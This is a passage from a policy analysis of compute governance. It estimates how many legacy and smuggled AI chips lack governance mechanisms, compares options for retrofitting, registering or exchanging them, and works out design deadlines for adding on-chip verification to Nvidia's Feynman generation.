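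China's own chips will probably lack any mechanism that the United States designs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. That is still a lot of computing power. By Voronoi's count, Huawei shipped at least 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need a little over four months to ship enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days.

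Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, had reached the country illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Trade records offer some support. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

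According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the American hyperscalers, because that would take millions of chips. This is more reassuring for someone who wants the United States to stay ahead than for someone trying to verify a limit on training, because the smuggled chips, at the median estimate, could complete more than three Grok 4-sized training runs in 90 days.

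Elsewhere, a few well-known companies own most of the stock. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government could find most legacy chips by asking these five companies for their inventories. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* research also tracks large sites through satellite images and building permits, but the sites it had identified by July 2026 accounted for only about 27 percent of the world's computing power, so company records would reveal much more than this tracking.

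Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal what it is being used for. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. A regulator would have to ask the cloud company which chips lack the mechanism, then ask that company or its customer what those chips are running.

The concentration will also decline as the chips age and pass to second owners, whom nobody tracks. Legacy chips are therefore easiest to find around the start date, which is a reason to register them then. If governments do this, a late start does less harm, because they would at least know where most of the extra legacy chips are.

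### When the remainder is tolerable

The acceptable amount of uncovered computing power depends on what a rule forbids and how quickly someone would notice a violation. For a limit on training, the number of H100s needed to break it is:

H100s needed = operations forbidden ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × seconds before detection)

**For a domestic rule**, the uncovered chips are tolerable if no single owner could secretly gather and power that many of them. The largest group under one owner's control matters more than the total, because a government can demand records from companies and search their buildings.

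Suppose a country forbids unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations and would detect one within 90 days. Finishing such a run before being detected would take about 37,000 H100s and 50 megawatts. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.1 billion new, and few organisations could hide a project of that size from their own government. If the large cloud companies had registered their legacy chips and checked what customers ran on them, the country could probably tolerate an uncovered share of 16 percent or more. It would have to review that share regularly, though, because training methods may improve. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, about 9,000 H100s could train an equally capable model after two years.

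**For a treaty between rivals**, the uncovered chips are tolerable if neither state could use all those it might hold, including hidden ones, to gain a decisive advantage before the other could detect the breach and respond. This test is much stricter because a state can pool chips from many owners, supply the power and keep inspectors away. Each side also has to plan for the high end of the estimates, which for chips smuggled into China is 1.6 million rather than 660,000.

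If a treaty set the same limit of 10^26 operations, a secret project that ran undetected for a year could reach it with only about 9,000 H100s and 13 megawatts. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if smuggled chips were a third of the total. Even if inspectors accounted for 95 percent of them, the remaining 100,000 would be 11 times what the project needed.

A treaty with a higher limit could tolerate more hidden chips. If it allowed each side runs of up to 10^28 operations, the same 100,000 hidden H100s could add only about 11 percent of that in a year. The count of old chips therefore has to be nearly complete only if the cap on training is strict.

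## Covering or removing chips that are already installed

The fastest ways to cover legacy chips give the weakest evidence. Software that reports a chip's location is already available for Nvidia's H100 and later chips, but it depends on the owner's cooperation. Add-on hardware could give stronger evidence, but would take two to three years to develop and fit. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, legacy chips would by then provide only 6 to 16 percent of it. Retrofits are therefore most valuable when a rule has to account for nearly every chip, or when makers are adding few new chips.

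*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares software, firmware, add-on hardware and built-in hardware as ways for AI developers to prove how they use their chips. Only the first three can be applied to chips already in service. Ansari rates similar mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, or speculative.

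### Software on the host machine

An accelerator gets its work from an ordinary processor, called the host, in the same server. A program on the host can read the accelerator's identity and activity and report them over the internet.

To use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the owner installs a small program on each server, which sends readings on power, temperature, use and errors to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says that the program cannot change the server's settings and that its source code is public so owners can check what it collects. According to an Nvidia official cited in The Standard's report, the software estimates a chip's location from message delays, about as precisely as other internet-based location services.

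Nvidia's GPU fleet intelligence service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It monitors Hopper and later chips, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia does not list support for the older Ampere and Volta generations, which include the A100 and V100.

Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that Nvidia was considering support for both Hopper and Ampere, but the general release supported only Hopper. The H100 contains a signing key, so Nvidia may still be able to add attestation for it.

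The software leaves out Ampere and Volta, but chips older than Hopper provide a shrinking share of Nvidia's computing power. They provided 23 percent at the end of 2024 and, if the total has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, now provide about 4 percent. The software could therefore reach nearly all the computing power of Nvidia chips already in service if their owners installed it, but so far it covers just over 100,000 GPUs.

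Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States should raise that number. But 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say whether customers must install the tool on older equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says cloud companies in the region reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This gives Nvidia leverage over companies that want more of its chips, but not over people who bought old ones second-hand. Chinese regulators have also reportedly asked Nvidia whether location checks could be used to monitor customers, so some owners may refuse the tool for political reasons.

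Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers, which would check chips' locations by timing their replies, would cost under $1 million over several years, and rates software-based checks as near-term. In 2024, CNAS considered country-level checks ready to implement. The checks depend on protecting each chip's signing key, because anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable states.

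Host software can also give evidence of what a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) use readings that Nvidia's GPUs always provide to distinguish training from inference and other work, without slowing the chips. Petrie and Aarne describe software from the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security that gives stronger evidence. It uses keys in the hardware to sign a record of the code and data in a training run, which an auditor can check against the developer's account.

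Such a record can show how a developer used a chip but cannot stop the developer from running something else. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's supporting technology also worked only within a single server. They think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks.

### Signed firmware updates

Firmware is harder for an owner to change than host software. The H100 has secure boot, which accepts only firmware with the maker's cryptographic signature. Some devices also prevent the owner from reinstalling an earlier version after an update.

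A firmware update could add a form of licensing to chips that were sold without it, using processors already in the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores. Some of them form a management processor with access to the whole GPU, including its memory controllers. New firmware might require periodic authorisation for the GPU to keep working. A regulator could then renew the authorisation only after seeing evidence that the owner had followed the rule.

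The maker has to write and sign the update, and the owner has to install it. Several companies make parts of an accelerator board, so a regulator might be able to work with one of the others if the main chip designer refused. Makers are less likely to support older chips. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main software platform in 2025 and has little commercial reason to develop a new feature for those chips.

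Firmware on the accelerator gives better evidence than a program on the host, but outsiders cannot easily confirm what that firmware does on a proprietary chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also warn that makers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies. Ansari rates remote attestation built on existing commercial features as near-term, but a version that can withstand a state with physical access to the chips still needs research and development.

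Remote disablement also requires research and development, and Ansari considers it politically speculative because many states would not accept another country's power to switch off their chips. A mistake in an update for remote disablement could shut down working chips worldwide. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the risk of abuse but not of a software fault.

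### Replacing a part on the board

Technicians can replace some parts of a server without touching the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne propose putting a "guarantee processor" in one of these parts. This small chip would check whether the accelerator's work follows a rule, then sign the result. It could report that a developer had complied without revealing the developer's model or data.

The network card is a promising place to add governance features to installed chips. A large training run constantly sends data between servers through their network cards. A modified card could observe which servers were working together and encrypt the data so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with the wider network would take computation equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity, compared with about 11 percent for encrypting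 its exchanges with its own memory. Work within a single server can bypass the card, but the card can also read the accelerator's memory if the system allows it.

Another candidate is the management controller, which monitors a server's power and health. In some newer servers it is a plug-in module, so it is easy to replace. Changing it is also less likely to slow the machine. But the accelerator's data does not flow through it, so its readings are easier to falsify.

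These parts could cover any generation of accelerator whose server has a suitable component, including chips from makers who don't participate. Outside companies could probably build them without the accelerator designer's help. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. But owners would have to give technicians access to their servers, and the largest cloud companies would have to replace network hardware they designed themselves. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be possible but costly.

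Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit. This is faster than designing a new accelerator because the added processor can be much simpler. Development takes most of that time, so a government that might need the device could pay for that work early and decide later whether to install it. Ansari rates the approach as requiring research and development.

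An add-on is easier to detach from the accelerator than a feature built into the chip, so Petrie and Aarne would put the add-on and the accelerator together in a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspections are frequent. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the accelerator if someone tampers with it, which could deter an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

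Sealed enclosures make repairs difficult. Staff at the Delta supercomputer replaced 0.8% of its H100s a year. At that rate, staff would have to open a sealed rack of 72 GPUs about once every 21 months to replace a GPU, and more often to repair other parts. Owners could install spare GPUs inside the enclosure or seal smaller groups of chips, but smaller enclosures have to fit each server design and its cooling more closely.

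### Measuring power and network traffic

External sensors avoid the need to trust the accelerator or its maker. They can cover chips of any generation or brand in a known datacenter if the owner lets someone install and inspect the sensors.

A chip's power use varies with its workload. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies how to identify the workload from physical signals such as power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current drawn by an H200, a close relative of the H100, to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. A whole datacenter is harder to monitor, because it runs many jobs at once on thousands of chips, and an owner who wants to hide something may alter the pattern of power use.

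*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate check based on network traffic. A device on the connection between a datacenter and the outside world would record the time and a short digital fingerprint of everything that passes through. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that the declared work matches those fingerprints. The method is meant to reveal undeclared work, so inspectors would still need another way to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

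A government could also limit the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger exchanges of data that training normally requires. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. But newer training methods can work with much slower connections. This weakens the limit, as it does the early proposal for a connection cap in chips.

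Precise monitoring might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Baker and colleagues suggest using one sensor per server rack where a larger margin of error is acceptable. The most thorough network taps would also require changes to proprietary hardware beside the chips. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as deployable now and reliably identifying AI work as near-term.

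A 2 percent error on a fleet of two million H100s would leave 40,000 chips unaccounted for. That is too many if a treaty sets a strict limit on training, but tolerable if the limit is high.

### Registration and inspection

A government can register installed chips without changing them. Asterisk magazine described the basic system in 2023. Advanced chips already carry manufacturers' serial numbers that are fairly hard to remove, and a registry would list each chip's owner and record every sale, breakdown and retirement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an international agreement that would start with unique identifiers and a registry and later add security features to chips.

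Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible in less than a year. Countries would declare their datacenters and the chips in them, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample. Cameras could monitor the chips between visits. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest adding seals that show whether an accelerator has been tampered with. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable and a registry as near-term. Registration can therefore begin well before add-on hardware is ready, and technicians will need the registry to find the chips they have to modify.

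Random checks can be efficient. If a fraction *p* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a check of *n* chips finds at least one missing is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a country registered two million H100s and then diverted 9,000 of them to a secret project. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing a missing chip after about 660 random checks. If it had diverted 100,000, they would need only about 60 checks. But these checks cannot find unregistered chips, and smuggled chips are the least likely to be registered.

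Chips can also be moved after an inspection. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian datacenter to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers after delivery to confirm its products are still there. Such visits are more useful if they are repeated and unannounced.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters of AI chips, register them and move them into declared facilities. It would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before transferring any chips. Gathering chips in fewer buildings would make inspection easier, but moving millions of them within four months would be far harder than listing them. Existing datacenters may have no spare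 power or cooling for chips from elsewhere.

The main obstacle is compiling the first inventory of installed chips. The records of the five largest American owners would quickly account for most of the computing power, but chips that had changed hands would take longer to find. Sales records, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies could help.

### Exchange and retirement

Some owners will have chips that nobody can retrofit cheaply or inspect often enough. A government could require or pay them to exchange those chips for new ones with the governance mechanism.

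When shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, chips shipped in the past year make up about 60 percent of the installed stock, and older chips make up the other 40 percent. If makers kept producing at the past year's average rate and used all their output for exchanges, they could replace every chip more than a year old in 40/60 of a year, or eight months, and the whole stock in 100/60 of a year, or 20 months. The eight-month figure applies if software or firmware can cover the newest chips, so that only the older ones need replacing.

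The time depends heavily on growth. The table measures the stock in computing power and assumes a six-year service life.

| Growth factor before the exchange | Past year's share of the stock | Time to replace everything older | Time to replace the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 8 months | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 37% | 21 months | 33 months |
| 1.3 | 29% | 29 months | 41 months |
| 1 (no growth) | 17% | 60 months | 72 months |

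These times could be shorter during a boom because chipmakers produce faster at the end of the year than they do on average over that year. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers could replace the whole stock in about nine months. When growth is slow, an exchange takes years, and legacy chips also remain a large share of the stock for longest. An exchange is impossible if production has stopped.

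The calculation leaves out the cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. Epoch AI's figures imply a lower average of about $15,000 per H100-equivalent sold in 2025. At that price, replacing the 6.7 million H100-equivalents that were more than a year old at the end of 2025 would cost about $100 billion, and replacing all 20 million about $300 billion. Owners would get newer chips, so a government might not have to pay the full amount.

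Buying chips back without replacing them could be cheaper, depending on how much income they still bring in. The A100 in the earlier rental example brings in about $4,700 a year after running costs, so an owner who expected to use it for two more years would want roughly $9,300 for it. The V100s in the second-hand cluster cost $60 each, so 100,000 would have cost $6 million at that price. A government could therefore start with the oldest chips, though a large buy-back would push up their price.

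Newer chips need less electricity for the same computation, so power is less of a problem than it first appears. But the newest racks need liquid cooling and draw more power in less space, so some older datacenters would need rebuilding to house them.

Installation adds one or two quarters between delivery and operation, which would extend the eight months to between 11 and 14. Owners also lose computing time while technicians remove the old servers and test the new ones.

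The larger loss would be the growth that owners had expected. If, for eight months, every new chip replaced an old one, the world's AI computing power would not grow. AI companies would strongly resist this, so a partial exchange is more realistic. Suppose output kept growing 2.5-fold a year and makers reserved 10 percent of it for exchanges. After two years, the legacy share would be about 8 percent instead of 16 percent, and total computing power would be about 8 percent lower than without the exchange. Replacing all the legacy chips would take about two years and seven months.

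Some owners will refuse any offer, including those who most want to avoid the rule. An exchange might collect nearly all the chips from large cloud companies but hardly any of the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China. It would then sharply reduce the share of uncovered chips without reaching most of the ones that cause the greatest concern.

An exchange also fails if the old chips go to new owners. To prevent this, the draft treaty would treat broken, surplus and retired chips as working until officials certify their destruction. It would also bar countries from destroying chips without supervision, since a false report of destruction would be an easy way to remove a chip from the registry. These rules would be useful even without an exchange, because chips leave service every year and few owners have to prove where they went.

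### Matching the options to a rule

A government can combine these options, for example by registering all legacy chips, monitoring the newer ones with software and buying back the oldest. The table gives the strictest rule that each option could reasonably support.

| Option | Legacy chips within reach | Ansari's readiness rating | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Nvidia's Hopper and later, if owners install it | Near-term for location checks | Export checks on cooperative companies, or domestic reporting |
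| Signed firmware | Chips with secure boot and continued support from the maker | Near-term, but research needed to resist a hostile state | Domestic usage reports, and later licences |
| Replacement network card or management controller | Servers with a suitable part, whatever the chip's generation | Requires research and development | A treaty limit on training, if inspectors can check the enclosures |
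| Power and network measurement | Any chip in a known datacenter | Deployable for coarse power readings, near-term for identifying AI work | A high limit on training, where small errors are acceptable |
| Registration with inspection | Any chip that inspectors can find | Inspection deployable, registry near-term | Domestic licensing, export checks, or a treaty limit on the number of chips |
| Exchange with certified destruction | Any chip whose owner agrees or has to comply | Not rated | A ban on chips without the mechanism, or a strict treaty if hidden stocks are small |

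## Setting the deadline for a hardware design decision

Suppose a government wants at least 90 percent of the world's AI computing power to have an on-chip mechanism by January 2032. If shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, all new chips must have it from about mid-2029. Chips take years to design, so makers would have to commit well before then. Nvidia's last announced generation that could meet the target is Feynman, due in the second half of 2028. The company will probably freeze Feynman's design by mid-2027.

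### From specification to shipment

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chipmaking into thirteen stages. Engineers first decide what the chip should do and how to split it into blocks. They then describe its behaviour in a kind of code called RTL and test that code, which can take up to 70 percent of the project's effort. Once the tests meet their goals and no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the code. After this design freeze, engineers may only fix bugs, and each fix needs a formal review and new tests.

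Design software then turns the code into a layout of circuits and wires. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. The factory makes masks, which work like stencils for each layer of the chip, and uses them to print the wafers. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Correcting it can require a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars and adds months. Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay costs billions, so chipmakers have good reason to refuse late additions.

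Chipmakers rarely publish their schedules, and outside estimates of the time from concept to tape-out vary. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years for a custom chip designed from scratch. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years for a high-performance one. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* gives three to four years, though Synopsys sells design software and was advertising a customer's faster result. The later steps are more predictable. At the most advanced factories, preparing the masks takes two to three months, according to *ZettaLith* (2025), and making the wafers takes another three to four months.

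Two recent examples show how long the steps after tape-out take. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that the company had taped out six chips of its Rubin generation (Taipei Times, 2025). A year later, Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). OpenAI designed Jalapeño, its first chip, with Broadcom for inference. It taped out the chip in November 2025, had working silicon about six months later, and had a second version in the factory by August 2026. Production will grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year.

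| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to tape-out | 1.5 to 4 years | Trade press and a software vendor |
| Masks | 2 to 3 months | *ZettaLith* |
| First wafers | 3 to 4 months | Wong and colleagues |
| Testing and corrections before first shipments | 5 to 7 months | Rubin's year after tape-out, less the two steps above |
| Growth to full volume | About a year | Jalapeño's production plan |

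A new accelerator takes roughly 2.5 to 5 years from concept to first shipment, and the last year is mostly manufacturing and testing.

### Which announced chips are still open to change

Nvidia updates its AI chips every year and introduces a new architecture about every two years. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* lists Vera Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), citing supply-chain sources, puts Feynman in the second half of 2028 and reports that Nvidia was already moving engineers and suppliers to Feynman in August 2026.

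Nvidia has not said when it will freeze Feynman's design. If Feynman follows Rubin's timing, it will tape out in the second half of 2027. Assuming layout takes six to twelve months, the freeze would come between mid-2026 and mid-2027. A small, self-contained block might still get in, but it is probably too late to add a mechanism that needs connections throughout the chip.

| Design | Expected | Open to a new on-chip mechanism in December 2026? |
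|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Shipping | No |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Almost certainly not, as it must be at or near tape-out |
| Nvidia Feynman | Second half of 2028 | Barely, and probably not after mid-2027 |
| Nvidia's next design | Not announced | Yes |
| Google's current TPUs | Shipping | No |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | First use by the end of 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's second generation | No date given | Doubtful |
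| OpenAI's third generation | No date given | Yes |

The last two judgements rest on OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), which describes the second generation as "deep in development" and the third as "taking shape". It is harder to tell which of Google's designs are still open to change, because Google tends to announce a TPU only months before customers can use it. A regulator would have to ask Google directly.

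Even Nvidia's long roadmap gives little warning. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, Nvidia first disclosed Rubin in June 2024. Huang said 14 months later that the chips had taped out. A regulator who started work on the day of the disclosure would have had perhaps six months before the design freeze. At its 2026 conference, Nvidia announced nothing beyond 2028, so the public has not heard of the designs that are easiest to change.

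Designs sometimes change late. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) describes a reported decision to build Rubin Ultra from two pieces of silicon instead of four because the larger version was too hard to manufacture. But that change made the product simpler, so it is little evidence of whether Nvidia would accept a new feature at the same stage. Products are also sometimes delayed. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes that delay to problems with a circuit board in the rack. Nvidia has since said its roadmap is intact, without addressing the reported delay.

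### Where "3.7 to 7.9 years" comes from

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long a mechanism built into accelerators would take to displace chips without it from frontier AI development. They count from the time a maker starts active work:

1 to 4 years to add it to all leading designs + 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips = 3.7 to 7.9 years

If makers started in December 2026, the process would end between August 2030 and late 2034.

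Petrie and Aarne call the first input "a rough estimate". They note that Nvidia does not publicise its design schedules and that some sources say a major change takes three years from design to rollout. One year is hard to believe for a feature in the chip itself, since Rubin needed a year after tape-out alone. It might be enough for a separate component on the accelerator's circuit board, which Petrie and Aarne also count as built in. A more realistic minimum for the chip is two years, with a few months to design and test the feature, at least six months for layout, and a year from tape-out to shipment. Their estimate also covers all leading designs, so it has to allow for the slowest maker.

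The two ends of the second input match Epoch AI's median frontier lifespans for all designs and for the V100 and later designs, rather than being a low and a high estimate. Both figures count from the release of the *old* design. If the last design without the mechanism came out a year before the first one with it, the old design would have 1.7 to 2.9 years left at the frontier when the new chip arrived. On this point, the estimate is about a year too pessimistic.

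It is too optimistic for anyone worried about more than frontier training, because chips no longer at the frontier can still do a great deal. For them, a better second input is the time legacy chips take to fall to 10 percent of computing power. That is 2.5 years if shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, or 4.2 years if they grow 1.5-fold. Adding two to four years for the design gives a total of 4.5 to 6.5 years in the first case and 6.2 to 8.2 in the second.

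Other published estimates look similar, but they are not independent, and their agreement mostly shows how few people have tried to make one. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years of development and a further 4 years for the mechanism to spread, using figures from a 2024 CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne also co-wrote. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives 6 to 12 years for tamper-proof hardware in major datacenters, and it takes its development time from the same CNAS report.

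Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They expected companies to build enormous datacenters between 2025 and 2030, and thought that AI development after 2030 might still run on the same hardware. Makers can no longer meet that goal with a feature built into the chip, because they have already designed the chips that will ship in 2027. A retrofit could be a stopgap. But missing the goal matters less if growth continues. Chips installed by the end of 2027 would provide 6 percent of the world's AI computing power three years later at 2.5-fold growth, compared with 23 percent at 1.5-fold growth.

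### How much time AI saves

OpenAI (2026) reported that the Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. OpenAI used its own models to help explore possible circuits, shorten the cycle of design and testing, and shrink the parts that do arithmetic.

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months to tape-out for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, starting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Their figure is more useful for setting a deadline, because a governance requirement has to reach the designers while they are still deciding what to build. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the design speed to Broadcom, which reuses tested circuits from one custom chip to the next. Jalapeño's schedule after tape-out is no faster than Rubin's. OpenAI plans to start using the chip about 13 months after tape-out,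 or roughly two and a half years after the project began.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, models how much such tools could shorten the whole schedule. In the middle scenario, writing the code becomes four times as fast and verifying it twice as fast, but fabrication speeds up by only 3 percent, so the total time falls by 32 percent. A cautious scenario saves 14 percent and an ambitious one 50 percent. Wang made up the inputs to show how the parts interact, so these are not forecasts. Savings of this size would cut Petrie and Aarne's upper figure of four years to between 2 and 3.4 years.

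Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, thinks development could take a third of today's time. A four-year project would then take 16 months. Unless manufacturing and testing also became much faster, only about four of those months would be left for the work before tape-out. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, finds that makers could probably shorten the time from tape-out to mass production somewhat by spending more than is now profitable. A government that wanted the chips sooner could cover the extra cost.

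Relying on the fastest schedule is risky for security features. Wang warns that when AI tools write both a circuit and its tests, the same mistaken assumption can end up in both, and an attacker needs only one such mistake. Wang also cites a 2024 industry survey in which 75 percent of chip projects missed their schedule and only 14 percent had working silicon at the first attempt. Two to three years is a reasonable planning range for a simple feature with AI-assisted design. A tamper-resistant meter that exists only as a proposal or an early prototype could still take four years.

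### Counting back from January 2032

The share formula can be turned around to give the time *t* that legacy chips need to shrink to a target share *s*:

*t* = −ln(*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*^−*L*) ÷ ln *g*

With a target of 10 percent, a service life *L* of six years and every maker taking part, the dates are as follows.

| | Growth factor 2.5 | Growth factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the legacy share to reach 10% | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
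| All new chips carry the mechanism from | Mid-2029 | Late 2027 |
| Latest start if design takes 1 year | Mid-2028 | Late 2026 |
| Latest start if design takes 2 years | Mid-2027 | Late 2025 |
| Latest start if design takes 4 years | Mid-2025 | Late 2023 |

At the faster growth rate, which is close to the present one, a four-year project is already about 18 months late, while a two-year project can start as late as mid-2027. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, even a one-year project would already be slightly late.

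These dates are about six months too late. Continued sales of the previous design would add about three months of delay, as Hopper's did after Blackwell's launch, and installing the new chips would add at least three more. The first design with the mechanism would therefore have to go on sale around the start of 2029, and a two-year project would have to begin around the start of 2027. That roughly matches the estimated date of Feynman's design freeze.

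The next table shows the effect of missing a generation. It assumes that each new design goes on sale in October, that the changeover and installation take six months in total, and that all other makers follow Nvidia's schedule.

| First design with the mechanism | On sale | Uncovered share in January 2032, growth factor 2.5 | Growth factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 2028 | 8% | 26% |
| An update a year later | 2029 | 20% | 44% |
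| The next full architecture | 2030 | 50% | 71% |

If the mechanism missed Feynman, the share of the world's AI computing power without it would more than double, even if growth continued. The 2029 update might not offer a second chance, because updates reuse much of the earlier design and Nvidia might not want to change its security hardware for an update. If the mechanism had to wait for the next architecture, half of the world's AI computing power would lack it on the target date. With steady 2.5-fold growth, that share would fall to 10 percent in late 2033 instead of late 2031.

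A product delay has the same effect as a late decision. If Feynman were delayed by six months, the 8 percent would become 12 percent, and the target would be missed even if the decision had been made on time.

### The case for waiting

Rules change faster than chips. The US executive order that required developers to report large training runs lasted 15 months, less time than most makers need to design an accelerator. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is still in force, but Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it tenfold. A chip with either threshold fixed in its circuits would have enforced an outdated rule for most of its service life, as might a chip built to the early proposal for a connection cap.

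A flaw in silicon also lasts as long as the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through an accelerator. Each block disables part of the chip unless it has recently received a valid licence, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The key used to check licences is wired into the silicon, which makes it hard to tamper with but impossible to replace. Anyone who stole the matching private key could issue valid licences for every chip that relied on it. To limit the damage, Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key and requiring several parties to approve a licence.

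Buyers and makers worry that a mechanism that lets a regulator stop a chip might also let someone else stop it or spy on its owner. In Petrie's design, an attacker who destroyed every copy of the private keys would permanently disable the chips. Such fears already affect sales. In August 2025, after Beijing raised concerns, Huang had to deny that the H20, a chip Nvidia makes for China, contained backdoors, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia's Huang Confirms Rubin Tapeout at TSMC*. The H20 had no such governance mechanism, and a chip that openly had one would attract more suspicion, which a promise from its maker would not remove.

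Petrie and Aarne want independent inspectors to be able to check that the hardware contains no hidden surveillance, hidden controls or deliberate weaknesses, and they propose publishing the design of the security processor. Petrie adds that auditors could take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. Both measures take time, so a rushed design is more likely to lack them.

### The case for acting now

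Once a chip design is frozen, a mechanism can no longer be added to it, and the chips made from it will be in service for about six years. Ansari adds that developing and spreading the mechanisms a treaty would need most could take about as long as chipmaking will stay concentrated among a few makers. A government that waits for a settled rule might no longer have influence over enough of the makers.

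The hardware itself need not cost much, so the main drawback of acting early is the risk of problems afterwards. Ten thousand of Petrie's blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's area, and chip designers routinely add blocks made by other companies. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open-source security processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, a small project for a company of Nvidia's size.

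### Flawed chips fade too

Growth in total computing power dilutes flawed chips just as it dilutes chips with no mechanism. Suppose a flawed mechanism ships for two years before a corrected one replaces it. Two years is realistic because makers would already have frozen the next design by the time anyone found the flaw in the field. The table shows the flawed chips' share of all computing power, assuming a six-year service life.

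| Years after the corrected design ships | Growth factor 2.5 | Growth factor 1.5 |
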